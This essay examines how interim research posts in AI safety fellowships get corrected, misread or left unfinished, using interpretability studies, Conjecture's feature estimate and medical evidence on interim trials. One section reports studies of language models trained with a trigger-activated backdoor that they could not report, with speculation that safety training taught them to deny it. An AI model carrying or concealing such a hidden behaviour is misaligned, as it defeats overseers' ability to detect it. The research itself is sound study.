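The second paper shows how slowly a correction can spread, even among collaborators. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder. Their main experiments still used the old direction, from the original activation to the target, although they cite Lee's study for its result on reconstruction errors. They found the old gap again, with the output changing most sharply after an average of 41 steps towards real activations and 52 towards random ones. Their most careful imitations of real activations came close to the real ones, at 43 steps.

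Their other experiment started from the imitations and pushed towards random points. It is less vulnerable to the problem because it compares starting points rather than directions. The imitations had weaker plateaus than real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations have structure that a loose collection of dictionary elements lacks.

In October 2025, a study from PIBBSS, another summer fellowship, traced the plateaus in a larger version of GPT-2 to the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Holding these blocks' outputs fixed made the plateaus disappear. This partly answers Heimersheim's question to Lawrence about how a model is so stable.

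A research update from March 2026 studied sensitive directions again. Its random directions were differences between activations from unrelated texts, much like Lee's improved baseline. In three newer models, directions for known contrasts, such as English and Mandarin, changed the activations in later layers much sooner than random directions did. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones. The update therefore supports Heimersheim's original idea that some directions are special, but with different evidence. It also lists an alternative explanation still to be tested, which Lawrence had suggested in a comment 20 months earlier.

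Three months later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) introduced a more demanding test, which pushes an activation along two candidate features at once. If the model responds only to the overall size of the push, after allowing for its sensitivity to each direction, the mixture works as well as a push along one feature. If noise suppression protects the features specifically, the mixture should work less well. An exponent $p$ measures the difference, where $p=2$ means that both kinds of push work equally well and a higher value means that the mixture works less well. The estimates were above 2 for three kinds of candidate features, including those from sparse autoencoders, and the result for known contrasts held in six models. This is better evidence for error correction than anything in the July report, though ordinary learned robustness remains a possible explanation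 for the plateaus themselves.

### Why readers missed it

Any reader could have found the baseline problem in July 2024, because the methods appendix explains that each direction is the difference between a target and the original activation. Heimersheim thanks the whole Apollo team for discussing the results, so colleagues missed the flaw too. Lawrence objected to the interpretation of the results, which a knowledgeable reader can judge from a summary and a few plots. Readers would find the baseline problem only by working through the method line by line or by needing the method for an experiment.

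Public code might have helped. Arike's team withheld its code in 2024 because others could have used the tasks to train more goal-directed models, and Heimersheim uploaded the notebooks only in 2025. Without code, readers can sometimes suspect a technical fault, as Charlie Steiner did with Conjecture's penalty, but they cannot easily confirm it.

This kind of checking takes time, which is a difficulty for fellows. Lee's post appeared nine weeks after Heimersheim's report, a gap almost as long as the research phase of that summer's MATS cohort. A fellow who posts in week four may get objections to the question or the interpretation before the programme ends, but readers may well find a flaw in the method only afterwards.

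## Premature claims and unfinished projects

Readers can start repeating a tentative claim long before anyone finds a fault in it. In December 2022, Conjecture's report presented evidence, described as very weak, that a small language model represented over 100,000 features. The model passes 256 numbers per token from layer to layer, so that would be about 390 features per dimension. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure.

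### The figure and its caveats

The team based the figure on the absence of inactive dictionary elements, which suggested that the layer might hold more features than even the largest dictionary. They also considered more ordinary explanations, such as noise in the data. They advised readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt" and wrote that they were "not at all confident" in the result.

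They nevertheless argued that, if the estimate was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models, and it might be better to build models without superposition in the first place. A reader who found that argument interesting had to remember the estimate but could easily forget the warning that came with it.

In a later comment on the Conjecture post, Sharkey wrote that many people seemed to read too much into the figure despite the qualifications, and that leaving it out could have prevented this. Sharkey gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how common the misreading was.

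The team's follow-up suggests that the figure may have been much too high. It estimated 512 to 1,024 features for a model of width 16, or 32 to 64 per dimension, which is six to twelve times fewer than before. This estimate was also very tentative and concerned a different model, so it does not refute the first one. But the team came to suspect undertraining, which could explain why none of the original elements had stopped activating.

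The old figure stood for about two months after Sharkey and colleagues had better evidence, because they did not post the follow-up until the end of April 2023. In June, *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers* reproduced all the follow-up's core results on a model twice as wide.

Readers could see from the label that the project was unfinished. But the label applied to the whole post, including the result on artificial data, which held up, so readers could not use it to judge which claims to trust. The detailed caveats were more useful for this, but they were in the body of the text, and anyone who quoted the figure elsewhere could omit them.

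### Why posted results tend to be too large

Careful wording also cannot cure a bias that arises when researchers decide whether to post at all. Suppose many teams study something whose true effect is 0.2 on some scale. Halfway through, each team has enough data to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly how far a typical estimate misses. A team posts only if its estimate exceeds 0.4, two standard errors above zero. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the average posted estimate is

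$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true effect, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $c$ is the cut-off. The fraction is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$ divided by the area under the curve to the right of $z$. With these numbers, $z$ is 1 and the fraction is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.5, so the average posted estimate is about 0.5. About one team in six posts its estimate, and a reader who averages the posted estimates will think the effect is two and a half times its true size.

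If the teams wait until they have twice the data, the standard error falls to about 0.14 and the cut-off, still two standard errors, falls to about 0.28. More than a quarter of the teams then post, and their average estimate is about 0.37, so waiting removes a little under half of the exaggeration.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real project may have a much larger effect or much better data. Every team in the example analyzed its data correctly, and the bias arises only because five teams in six post nothing. A team can avoid it by posting whatever it has on a fixed date, such as the end of week four. Its estimate will be just as imprecise, but as likely to be too low as too high.

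*Publishing interim results of randomised clinical trials in peer-reviewed journals* compared the interim and final effects of 58 trials. The final effect was smaller in 39 of them and the same size or larger in 19, whereas chance alone would give a roughly even split. It shrank by a fifth or more in 11 trials and grew markedly in 3. The direction fits the example, but the change was modest in most trials, presumably because an interim analysis of a large trial already has a lot of data. A four-week project often has much less data.

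### How much fellowship work gets finished

Nobody seems to have counted how many interim posts from fellowships lead to finished work. The closest figures are from the four-month MATS extension that began in April 2024, which accepted 36 of 50 applicants. None of the 36 left early, and MATS reports that about 75% published their research in some form.

MATS counted papers, forum posts and code as publications, so the 75% of fellows who published includes more than those with finished projects. The figures draw on surveys with 16 and 18 responses, and MATS doesn't make clear how many people the 75% covers. It also reports that 57% had papers accepted, but describes this in one place as a share of those who had published and in another as a share of the whole cohort. If the first description is right, 43% of all fellows had papers accepted.

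The fellows also needed their mentor's endorsement, funding and a good research plan to get in. If about a quarter of this group published nothing, even with four extra months, the share is probably higher among fellows who stop when the main programme ends.

All four labelled reports were followed by later work. Huben's team published a full paper on sparse autoencoders, though only after Sharkey, who supervised it, had left Conjecture. Heimersheim's report led to the corrected baseline and two papers from LASR Labs, and Arike's team published its goal drift paper 15 months after its interim report. This is a better record than one would expect from the MATS figures, but four posts are too few to give a rate, and a search for interim reports is more likely to find those that later work has cited.

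### From "Mechanisms of Awareness" to a paper

The sequel to the fourth post is harder to recognise, because it has a different title and a broader subject. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* looked for the mechanism behind an earlier finding that a model trained on risky choices also describes itself as risk-seeking. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from a set of 288, using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

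An add-on at a single layer was enough. The researchers ran an encyclopedia passage on poetry through the original model and the one trained to be safe, and compared the outputs of layer 22. The difference pointed in nearly the same direction at every token except the first, so the add-on had learned to push the activations in that direction whatever the text. Researchers call such a fixed push a steering vector. Training a steering vector directly, without the add-on, worked even better on questions held back from training.

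In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the same model and risk task, and again found that layer 22 worked best and that the add-on acted as a steering vector. They added two tasks. In one, the model must identify a city, known only by a codename, from its distances and directions to other places. In the other, it must describe a mathematical function after seeing only inputs and outputs. They also released their code and data.

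The paper's main text does not mention the post, but the two overlap so closely that the paper almost certainly completes the same project. Wang and colleagues also say they did part of the work at MATS, so the post may be the second of the four to come out of a fellowship.

The post had also suggested that the model might have no separate mechanism for self-awareness, since steering affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. A commenter objected that the comparison questions still asked about general tendencies, even though they left out the word "you", so awareness might still require something more. The author agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. The paper's main text drops the suggestion and focuses on the steering vectors, for which the evidence was better.

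One problem remained in the paper. The earlier study had found that a model trained to act riskily only after a certain trigger could partly report having this hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. In the post's first attempt to reproduce this, the untrained model reported a backdoor more often than the models that had one. The author suspected luck, the small size of the model or a bug. A second attempt, closer to the original set-up, also failed, and the author took this to rule out a bug. A commenter suggested that training the model to act safely without the trigger may have taught it to deny having a backdoor, because admitting to one sounds unsafe.

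Wang and colleagues tried again with both LoRA and steering vectors. The models learned the backdoor almost perfectly but still could not report it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the cause unsettled, so the final version is more complete than the interim one but no closer to an answer.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (November 2025) later used one of the paper's procedures for extracting a steering vector from a LoRA add-on.

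### Rates in other fields

Biomedical researchers have much better data on unfinished work. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) combined 425 studies that followed 307,028 conference abstracts. Researchers had published 37.3% of the abstracts in full. Allowing for different follow-up times, the review estimates that 46.4% of all abstracts and 68.7% of abstracts on randomised and controlled trials are published in full within ten years. Abstracts with a statistically significant result were 1.31 times as likely to be published in full as those without one.

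The last figure supports publishing interim posts. If researchers tend to abandon disappointing projects, anyone who reads only finished papers gets an overly optimistic picture. A public post lets others find the results of a project even if it is later abandoned.

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues studied interim reports of trials in a 2018 paper in the medical journal JAMA. According to MDedge's *Interim trial results may be misleading*, they found final results for 98 (61%) of 160 trials that were more than a year past completion. They could compare an interim and a final publication on the same outcome for 73 trials, and the conclusion had changed in 15 (21%) of them.

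| Interim conclusion | Final conclusion | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | No different | 6 |
| No different | Beneficial | 4 |
| No different | Harmful or possibly harmful | 3 |
| Beneficial | Harmful | 1 |
| Inconclusive | Not inferior | 1 |

Seven of the 15 changes removed a benefit reported in the interim publication. But four trials found a benefit only in their final results, so an interim result can also make an effective treatment look ineffective. The study's own figures also changed between versions. The conference version, *Bias Associated With Publication of Interim Results of Randomized Trials*, by Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, gave 57% for publication and 15% for changed conclusions.

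None of these percentages transfers directly to AI safety. Trials take years and usually fix their main outcome in advance, while a fellow can rerun an experiment in days and change the question halfway through, as Arike's team did. A conference abstract contains far less detail than a forum post, and a fellow may be content to finish a project with a second post. *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts?* treats unpublished trials as an ethical failure, because patients took risks on the understanding that science would benefit, whereas an abandoned study of GPT-2 mostly wastes researchers' time. Still, the medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect that many preliminary results will never get a final version, and that some of the rest will change.

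### The dispute over Conjecture's policy

Conjecture had a policy of posting research quickly. In June 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argued that the company's bar for publishing was too low, which made good work harder to find and lowered standards in the field. The critics, an anonymous group, complained of unclear assumptions, cherry-picked evidence and isolated observations that nobody followed up. In their view, all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They recommended internal peer review and explicit statements of confidence.

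The critics concentrated on two other posts and did not examine the sparse autoencoder report in detail. Their recommendation to include statements of confidence was sensible, but it would not have prevented the misreading of that report, because readers gave too much weight to the 100,000 features even though the report already contained such statements.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, partly because it also attacked the chief executive's character. They agreed that "our research output has been weak" and pointed out that they had said so before. But the two sides disagreed about the remedy. Conjecture's own retrospective had concluded that the company "overinvested in legibility and polish", whereas the critics found many of the posts hard to understand.

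A commenter offered a better defence. As they understood it, the company ran research sprints of about two weeks, wrote up each one as a preliminary report and moved on if the findings were not promising enough. The commenter argued that it was unfair to hold the posts to the standard of a conference paper, since most carried a warning. They also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on sparse coding and a related technique. Another commenter asked how funders were supposed to judge such an approach if not by its output. The critics welcomed the news about the independent researchers but insisted on counting the company's failures as well as its successes.

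Sharkey thought that the later uptake of sparse autoencoders partly validated a policy of "quick, scrappy results", and added in the comment on the Conjecture post that some of the policy's benefits show only over longer periods. The dates support this, since the critique came out three months before the first of the two large studies that used the method.

One successful report is still weak evidence for the whole policy. A company that posts every couple of weeks will sometimes succeed. The critics asked whether those successes justify the time readers spend on everything else, and nobody has measured that.

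One of the critics' worries was that people hoping for a place on MATS would hesitate to criticise Conjecture in public, because the company was the fiscal sponsor of MATS's London part and handled money for the programme. Open comments are a weaker check on an organisation that newcomers depend on.

### Safeguards in use

Woloshin and colleagues recommended putting the word "interim" in the title, explaining why the results are appearing early, and linking interim publications to final ones. The labelled forum posts already do the first, and the Conjecture report did the second. The third is harder because someone has to return to the old post to add the link.

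Forum authors can correct a post after publishing it, and *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* is a good model. Its changelog marks significant edits with one symbol and changed views with another, and dated footnotes show where many of the edits are, so returning readers can quickly see what has changed. A correction also needs to appear in the summary, because many people read only that, but Heimersheim's note did not appear there.

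LessWrong automatically lists later posts that link to an earlier one. Under the Conjecture report, the list includes the April 2023 follow-up and both replications. But the site orders the list by votes, so the follow-up comes eighth, below a post about a speech recognition model and a digest of AI safety discussions, and nothing in the list shows that it revises the language model results. A link to the follow-up, added by the author at the top of the report, would be more useful.

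Researchers can also release their code. Conjecture planned to do so only with a final report, and Wang and colleagues released theirs with the finished paper. Fellows may do better to release theirs at the interim stage, because they can still fix the errors readers find.

A closing note is useful when a project stops, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the project was abandoned or is just slow. Sharkey's comment on the Conjecture post is close to a closing note, although the research continued elsewhere. It links to the follow-up and the two later papers, explains what Sharkey would have done differently, and lists problems that sparse autoencoders still have. A fellow who has moved on to another job could write the essential part in three sentences, giving the date, the reason for stopping and the results that still seem sound.
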